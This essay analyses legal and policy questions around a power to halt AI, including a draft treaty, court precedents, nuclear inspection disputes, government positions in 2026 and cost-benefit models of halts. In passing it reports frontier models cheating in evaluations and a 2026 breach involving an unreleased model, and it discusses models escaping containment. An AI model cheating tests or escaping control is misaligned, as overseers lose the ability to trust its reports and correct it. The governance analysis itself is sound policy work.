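A treaty cannot take away the rights of countries that have not joined it. The draft AI treaty relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, which refers to an armed attack that "occurs", and governments disagree about how far this right allows force before an attack. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The owner of a data centre bombed in such a country would have no claim under the AI treaty, and that country's parliament might never have voted on the rules the attacker was enforcing.

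A member could withdraw with a year's notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. It would first have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still use force against it later. These terms prevent a country from joining, building up its chip industry and then leaving to train a superintelligence, but they also make it very hard for a country that relies on AI to leave.

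### The vulnerable world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a broader argument for powers like these in 2019. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology will almost certainly destroy civilisation unless governments become much better at preventing dangerous acts and cooperating worldwide. Robin Hanson quotes it in a reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

Bostrom imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Punishing bombers afterwards would not be enough, because some people do not fear punishment. The police would have to detect preparations and stop every attempt. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculated that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of the world's economic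 output if it cost about $140 per person per year. If the danger came from governments themselves, some global authority would have to restrain them.

He also warned that such surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion or help an intolerant majority suppress other ways of life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never get to try anything else. He did not conclude that the benefits outweighed these dangers. A comment on the forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics often miss how conditional his claim about mass surveillance is.

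Bostrom's argument is a reason to act on AI while frontier training still needs thousands of specialised chips, because governments can inspect data centres without watching everyone's home computer. They may lose that option if training becomes cheap enough. But his argument does not establish who should control the inspectors. He even noted that one superpower dominating the others could, in theory, be enough to prevent disaster.

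### Consent and national law

One objection is that experts who don't answer to voters would set the limits, while presidents and diplomats bargained over them in private. The surveillance could also continue after the danger had passed, because a later government might not want to give up its access to researchers' employment records. A government might also use those records for purposes other than the one for which it gained access.

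Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but consider the race to superintelligence a greater danger to democracy because it could leave one to ten people in control of the technology. They propose narrow powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. But their draft gives two governments most of that control and gives affected companies no way to appeal.

Defenders can answer that states would have to consent, parliaments could refuse to ratify, and national laws would carry out most of the rules. Consent offers less protection than it seems, because a country that refused could lose access to chips and face attack if it broke the limits. The draft has no article on ratification, so the process would depend on each country's constitution. The Communist Party controls China's legislature, which approves important treaties, so one of the council's two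 members would not answer to voters in a competitive election.

In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Presidents make many international agreements without asking the Senate, but such an agreement alone would not be enough to punish a company for training a model. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president could not turn a treaty obligation into binding domestic law on his own. Congress would have to pass a law setting the penalties, and American companies could challenge that law and the orders made under it in court.

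*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows that such a challenge can succeed. Prosecutors had used the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who put irritating chemicals on a love rival's door handle and letterbox. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because Congress had not clearly extended the law to ordinary local crimes.

American courts have also resisted treating later decisions by an international body as law. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington held that courts could not enforce, as domestic law, decisions that countries had made under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer. One reason was that enforcing them would raise doubts about handing lawmaking to an international body. A director-general's new training limit might therefore not bind American companies until Congress or an authorised agency adopted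 it. That would preserve a democratic check, but it could also make the thirty-day emergency power useless in the most urgent cases.

The right to withdraw gives more power to presidents than to legislatures. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), members of Congress challenged President Jimmy Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan without their approval, and the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. A president could probably withdraw from the AI agreement without Congress's approval, but Congress could not easily make an unwilling president withdraw.

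### What *Kadi* offers a company or researcher

In October 2001 a United Nations committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda. The European Union then froze his assets without showing him the evidence. In 2005 the Court of First Instance held that it had very little power to review the freeze, because the Union was carrying out a Security Council decision.

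The European Court of Justice (2008) disagreed. It held that European courts could review European measures that carry out Security Council resolutions, and that the freeze had violated Kadi's fundamental rights. It did not annul the resolution itself. If the European Union passed a law to carry out the AI agreement, a company could similarly ask European judges to review the law or an order under it.

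The remedy was slow. The court left the freeze in place for up to three months so that officials could correct their mistakes. The Commission sent Kadi a summary of the reasons, considered his reply and kept him on the European list. He sued again and finally won in July 2013, almost twelve years after the original listing and nine months after the United Nations had removed his name.

Under the 2013 judgment, if officials refuse to show the judges secret evidence, the judges must decide on the material they have. Under the same rule, officials who accused a researcher of prohibited work could not win by asking a court to trust an intelligence report it had never seen.

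But *Kadi* would not help much with a refusal to approve training. Lifting the freeze would have let Kadi use his money in Europe, but a European judge could not make an American or Chinese inspector approve a training run. If the judge allowed the company to train without approval, the coalition could treat the run as a violation, and members might respond with sanctions or with force, such as a missile launched from abroad, against which *Kadi* would offer no protection.

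The litigation improved the international procedure. In 2009, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to hear requests for removal from people on the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless the committee unanimously rejects it or refers the case to the Security Council. A similar office could hear companies and researchers under the AI agreement, but it would have to decide cases about training runs within days.

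### How countries dispute nuclear inspections

Scher and colleagues base much of their inspection system on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency's standard agreements let a government take many disputes to arbitration, but not the most serious finding, that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted. The agency's Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries, makes that finding.

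Governments can still dispute the technical evidence, and sometimes they are right. In 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and Iran said the traces had come from imported equipment. Pakistan later supplied parts for comparison, and in 2005 the agency reported that the results mostly supported Iran's explanation. AI inspectors should let another laboratory check their results, although two experts reading the same training code might disagree about whether it used a prohibited method.

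An inspection agency's findings also do not determine what powerful governments do next. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and the United States invaded within two weeks. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its obligations. Iran called the decision political. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined the strikes nine days later.

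Under the AI agreement, only two governments would sit on the body that judged the evidence, and either could attack without waiting for its judgment. Independent experts could at least review the evidence before any non-urgent attack. They could not stop a determined superpower, but they would make it harder for its leaders to mislead their legislature about the danger.

### Government positions in late 2026

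President Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports him as saying that the American government would watch the technology through the Justice Department. Mint's *'Russia hoax'! Trump rejects 'globalist scheme' to control AI at UNGA speech* quotes him as promising to encourage AI, "not rein it in". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile on their way to the United Nations to ask for oversight, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

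Before the meeting, leaders of more than 20 countries had called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'* reports that neither the United States nor China signed the call. In July China's president, Xi Jinping, had called for international cooperation on AI and said that no single country should dominate it. Calling for cooperation is a much weaker commitment than accepting American inspectors in Chinese data centres.

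António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, wanted countries to share information about safety risks and create a multilateral system for managing them. According to a Korean report, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026), President Emmanuel Macron of France instead proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build open-source frontier models, so that they would not depend on a great power. The MIRI draft would probably prohibit Macron's project, because a frontier model would exceed the draft's training limit.

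Trump's position did not rule out talks with China. On 25 September, according to Axios, his administration announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. Scher and colleagues recommend such a hotline as an early step towards their proposed agreement. The hotline needs no inspectors and gives neither government a veto over the other's training runs. A president would have to initiate any treaty that followed, because Congress cannot negotiate one.

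## Whether precaution justifies a power to halt AI

An official who halts an AI system will usually have to act before anyone knows whether it would have caused a catastrophe. Precaution can justify a halt only if the threat is realistic, the halt would reduce it, and the halt would not do comparable harm. Writers who apply these conditions to AI disagree about all of them.

### Reasons to act before there is proof

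*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI, even before scientists agree on the odds of extinction. It bases this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which it treats as a general principle of international law. It reasons that extinction would be irreversible and that experts generally agree the risk from AI is above zero. A risk above zero is too low a bar because, as Neil Manson argued, the precaution could also cause a catastrophe. A 2022 survey is better evidence for the paper's case, since over a third of the AI researchers who answered thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as a nuclear war. But even if the duty exists, a government could arguably meet it by making testing compulsory, without creating a power to halt AI.

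The argument for a halt power relies largely on the weakness of tests for dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues favour conservative limits because researchers cannot reliably predict when a system will develop such capabilities. Experts have badly misjudged new technology before. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls that the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 6 megatons in 1954 and got 15. The forum essay *Stop AI now* compares humanity to a chess player who can expect to lose to a much better one without knowing how. That comparison assumes that an advanced AI would be an opponent, which is the point in dispute. It also cannot help an official choose which system to halt, because it would apply whatever a system's test results were.

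Developers' own warnings are harder to dismiss, since companies normally play down the dangers of their products. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* quotes Dario Amodei's warning that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". In October 2025 the computer scientist Stuart Russell backed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. He describes this in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* as only a demand for "adequate safety measures", given that developers see a significant chance of extinction. Such warnings make it hard to call the threat imaginary, but they are poor evidence of its size. Companies may also benefit from them, because talk of danger makes a product sound powerful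 and can lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is evidence that does not depend on anyone's forecast. The model involved was unreleased, so a company's caution about releases would not have prevented the breach. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had expected such caution in the debate that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, where he doubted that a leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. The British finding that every frontier model tried to cheat in its evaluations also makes a good test result less reassuring.

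The breach was far less serious than an extinction, but it makes a smaller catastrophe realistic, such as agents disabling the computers of several hospitals. That risk could be enough to justify a halting power with a threshold like the FRONTIER Act's 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### Disputed odds

Ball said in the debate that nobody had explained persuasively how AI would cause extinction. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, thinks AI is dangerous in the way physics and biology are, perhaps more so. He opposes a long ban because he rejects the claim that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. But a ban can be justified without near-certainty. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5 per cent chance of crashing, and governments restrict some biological experiments at much lower odds.

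Ball agrees that lawsuits alone cannot deal with the largest risks and that other public policy makes sense for them. He would rather address the foreseeable ones, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, with narrower measures than with a large new regulator. He therefore disagrees with defenders of a halt power mainly about which measure to use and how much evidence officials need before acting.

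### The price of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) denies that a world without superintelligence is the safe option. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

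His simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would fall to 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

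In a more realistic model, people can wait while researchers make the launch safer. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after it (1/1,400). With ln as the natural logarithm, the wait that gives the longest life expectancy is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

The formula gives these waiting times:

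| Chance of catastrophe today | If it falls by 10% a year | If it halves every year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

In the 10 per cent column, people stop waiting once the chance that everyone dies has dropped to about 19 per cent. Bostrom adds refinements such as aversion to risk, and most of his results still favour delays of months or a few years. He suggests moving quickly until a capable enough system exists, then pausing before fully deploying it, because researchers can learn more from the real system than from its predecessors. He draws no firm policy conclusion, but his argument is compatible with a halt power that officials use late and briefly.

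In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and does not mention their consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Leaving out future people matters a great deal, because they would lose everything in an extinction and fairly little from a ten-year delay. The consent objection is less one-sided, since a patient who dies during a halt did not agree to the delay either. But a mistaken halt, unlike an extinction, leaves survivors who can reverse it.

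Bostrom's late pause also depends on a developer being able to safely contain a finished system while studying it, and the Hugging Face breach makes that doubtful. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, thinks governments would find it easier to stop now than once AI reaches human level.

The figure of 170,000 deaths a day greatly overstates the harm from most halt orders. A 45-day order against one model would delay medical progress only to the extent that researchers needed that model, and they could keep using others. A longer halt on all AI progress would do much more harm, though existing models would remain available and people would keep finding uses for them. One commenter on the forum post *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* expects economic growth to exceed 5 per cent a year even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, though this is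 only a guess.

### Development that moves elsewhere

If one country stops, developers in another may continue. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, as saying that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In the paper's own analysis, a joint moratorium can serve each country's interests if its leaders fear an uncontrolled superintelligence more than they value being ahead. It finds limited room for such an agreement now, but signs that this fear is growing. The philosopher Toby Ord is more hopeful. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he expects an agreement to become more plausible once leaders can see what dangerous systems do instead of relying on predictions.

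The objection that AI development would continue in other countries is strong against a national ban on superintelligence. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, proposes that Britain prohibit superintelligence on its own soil before it builds a coalition of states. Britain could set an example, but it would gain little protection until others joined. The objection is much weaker against an order to halt one faulty system. If an American company's agents are attacking hospitals, shutting them down stops that attack whether or not a Chinese company is training a better model.

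A halt can also move work within a country. Bostrom warns that if a pause exempts national security, development may shift from civilian companies to the military, where the public can see less of it. Such an exemption could let the most dangerous projects continue without outsiders who might notice a problem.

### Abuse of the power

Critics also fear that a body with the power to halt AI would itself become dangerous. Ball expects industries threatened by AI to use a general AI regulator as a "cudgel" against their new competitors. For example, politicians might require a developer to show that its model would not put anyone out of work. He also points out that somebody has to experiment with advanced systems to learn whether they are safe. If only an approved group may do so, the ban gives that group a monopoly over the technology.

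Monitoring creates further opportunities for abuse. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) rejects unrestricted government access to models and chips for this reason, and warns that an agency monitoring AI chips might use its access to control the public. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) adds that even a well-intentioned central authority is dangerous if it makes all the decisions, because everyone suffers from its mistakes.

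In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, without becoming totalitarian, and that one more ban would add little to state power. Their ban would also apply to governments, so officials could not use it to clear the way for a state project to build superintelligence. They think enforcement could stay unintrusive if governments act before better chips and algorithms make it possible to develop advanced AI on a laptop, which might take ten years.

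A ban on one clearly defined activity need not lead to dictatorship. But a discretionary power to halt individual models is more open to abuse, because officials can choose whom to use it against. Critics can cite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as an example, though only one of the two courts that examined it found unconstitutional retaliation.

### A simple test with invented numbers

The arguments on both sides fit into one inequality. A halt is worthwhile if:

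p × e × L > C + q × A

- p is the chance of a catastrophe if nobody orders a halt.
- e is the share of that chance the halt removes.
- L is the loss from the catastrophe.
- C is the cost of delay.
- q is the chance that officials abuse the power.
- A is the loss from that abuse.

The following numbers are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Let L be 10,000, e 0.5, C 40 and A 400. If p is 2 per cent, the halt prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100. If q is 5 per cent, the expected loss from halting is 40 + 0.05 × 400 = 60, so the halt has a net benefit of 40 units. The table shows the result for other values of p and q.

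| | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1% | +6 | −10 | −70 |
| p = 2% | +56 | +40 | −20 |
| p = 5% | +206 | +190 | +130 |

If the probability of catastrophe, p, is 2 per cent, whether a halt is worthwhile depends on how far one trusts the officials, but at 5 per cent it is worthwhile even if they are quite likely to abuse the power. This helps explain why people who think catastrophe likely tend to worry less about who controls the halt. They should worry more about displacement. If development elsewhere cuts the halt's effectiveness, e, to 0.2, a halt at p = 2 per cent prevents a loss of only 40 and is not worthwhile at any probability of abuse, q, in the table.

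### What checks add and what they cost

Checks such as hearings and court review make abuse less likely, but they can also delay a justified halt until some of the damage has happened. Suppose p is 2 per cent and q is 20 per cent, so that the halt causes 20 units more loss than it prevents. A set of checks lowers q to 5 per cent, but the delay lowers e from 0.5 to 0.4. The halt now prevents a loss of 80 and causes a loss of 60, so the checks make it worthwhile.

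The general rule is that a check is worth having if:

A × (fall in q) > p × L × (fall in e)

With these numbers, the check prevents 400 × 0.15 = 60 units of expected abuse. It reduces protection by 20 units if p is 2 per cent and by 100 units if p is 10 per cent, so it does more good than harm only when p is below 6 per cent. A legislature can therefore reasonably require a hearing before an ordinary order and let officials skip it in a grave emergency.

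Many checks do not delay a halt, because they apply after the order takes effect. An expiry date, published reasons, a prompt hearing afterwards and a duty to pay compensation for unlawful orders can all lower q while the system stays off. Early court review can do the same, unless a judge wrongly suspends a justified order. The FRONTIER Act's ban on court review for up to 45 days therefore does little to speed up a halt. It protects the government only against a wrongful suspension, and it removes developers' protection against a mistaken order by the secretary.

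A check can even raise e. If a company's engineers can explain at a hearing that officials have switched off the wrong component, the next order will work better. In 2011, ministers in Hesse closed RWE's reactor without hearing the company, and so gave up that kind of help.

### Unknown odds and unequal losses

Nobody can calculate p for a new kind of AI system with much confidence, but officials can still work out how high p must be for the halt to be worthwhile. In the first example, that threshold is 60 ÷ (0.5 × 10,000), or 1.2 per cent. If every serious estimate is above the threshold, officials do not need an exact figure. If the estimates range from 0.1 to 10 per cent, the calculation cannot show whether a halt is worthwhile, and someone has to decide how cautious to be. That choice is political, so the legislature should make as much of it as possible in advance.

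The terms also affect one another. The agency that might abuse the power will often produce the official estimate of p, and if it wants to punish a company, it has a motive to exaggerate p. An independent scientific finding would reduce the risk of exaggeration. Treating L as infinite would not help, because a critic could treat A as infinite too.

Adding up the losses also hides who bears them. The developer and its customers bear much of C, while the companies and people whom officials dislike bear most of A. Everyone bears L, including people not yet born. Even people alive today have reason to want different delays. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Bostrom's formula implies that someone who expects to live another ten years should want a delay of about four months, while someone who expects another sixty should want nearly thirteen years.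 He adds that sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch. A government could compensate a developer for a mistaken halt, but it could not compensate a patient who died because of the delay.

The people who run AI companies may accept more risk than the public would. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he found that selfish people who value their own survival should gamble even more. That possibility is one of the better reasons for letting a public body overrule a developer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds a little support by citing a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But an official cannot decide from a poll about superintelligence whether to halt a particular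 model, and the poll does not replace a vote in the legislature.

### A short renewable halt or an indefinite one

A halt does more harm the longer it lasts, while each further month probably adds less safety. Bostrom expects safety work to progress very rapidly in the first weeks or months after researchers have a finished system, fast for about another year, and more slowly after that. In another invented example, p × L is 200 and every three months of a halt does 25 units of harm through delay and expected abuse. If the first three months remove 30 per cent of the risk, the next three 15 per cent and the next three 5 per cent, they prevent 60, 30 and 10 units of expected loss. Officials should then renew the halt once and end it after six months, because a third period would do more harm than it prevented.

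Under an indefinite halt, officials may always find a reason to wait a little longer. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks the risk of repeated delay is greatest when one dominant actor or an international body controls the timing, because no competitor will force a decision.

Supporters of a long halt reasonably answer that safety research may need decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours a global halt that could last decades. Because governments are not ready to agree to one, it recommends first building the ability to stop, which it calls an "Off Switch". But a renewable halt can also last for decades if officials keep producing good evidence for it. Because they must produce that evidence, the renewable form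 is better for a power that officials exercise on their own judgement. A renewable halt works only if renewals do not become routine and if developers must fix the danger rather than wait for the order to expire.

The October 2025 call for a prohibition shows how hard it is to write a good condition for ending an indefinite halt. It requires scientific agreement and public approval but does not specify who would decide whether either had been reached. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports Ball's complaint that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Ball has a point, because a workable version would have to name a decision-maker, and some signatories might not trust that decision-maker.

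The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, offers a third possibility, in which the United States and China slow down together so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), several companies would keep scaling up slowly and disclose everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work. This answers Wildavsky's objection better than a complete stop, since researchers would continue to learn from stronger systems. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that the economy would still grow extremely fast, so the delay would cost less than a full halt. But the plan depends on an agreement between the two governments, which have so far agreed only to talk.

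### Who should prove what

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who debated Ball, wants companies to prove to independent experts that their systems are safe enough, as drug companies do. He thinks a law would not have to define superintelligence, because it could list unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and require each company to show that its model would not cause them.

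Ball replied that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials, for example, ask a manufacturer to show that the turbine blades and other parts meet technical standards, not that the aircraft will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write similar standards for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark answered that a company can give evidence about the level of risk, such as how many hours an aircraft flies between failures. That is a fair answer for measurable harms, but it works less well for loss of control. Nobody has agreed on what to measure there, so a company cannot know what evidence would be enough.

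The burden can also change as a project advances. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies should first notify the government of frontier training runs, later submit a structured argument that each run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually need approval in advance. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that governments decide how much risk is tolerable and developers show that they stay within it. Public officials would then still make the political choice, while the people who know the system best would do the technical work.

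A reasonable allocation for today's evidence would be:

| Stage | Who should carry the burden |
|---|---|
| Before a frontier training run | The developer gives notice and assesses the risks, but the government must justify stopping the run. |
| Before internal use or release of a model that could cause a catastrophe | The developer shows that it meets a published safety standard. |
| Emergency halt | The official identifies a realistic and serious threat, on incomplete evidence if necessary. |
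| Renewal | The official shows that the threat remains and that more time would reduce it. |
| Lifting the halt | The developer shows that it has met the stated conditions, and the official must then lift the halt or prove a remaining danger. |

Training comes first in the table because a mistaken refusal at that stage also prevents people from gathering evidence. The government should be able to require more if a training run could itself be dangerous, for instance because the system can act on the internet while it learns. The burden moves to the developer before internal use because a model can escape before it is released. It returns to the official at renewal because the government, after three months to investigate, should know more than it did on the first day. If it has learned nothing, it should have to explain why another three months would help.
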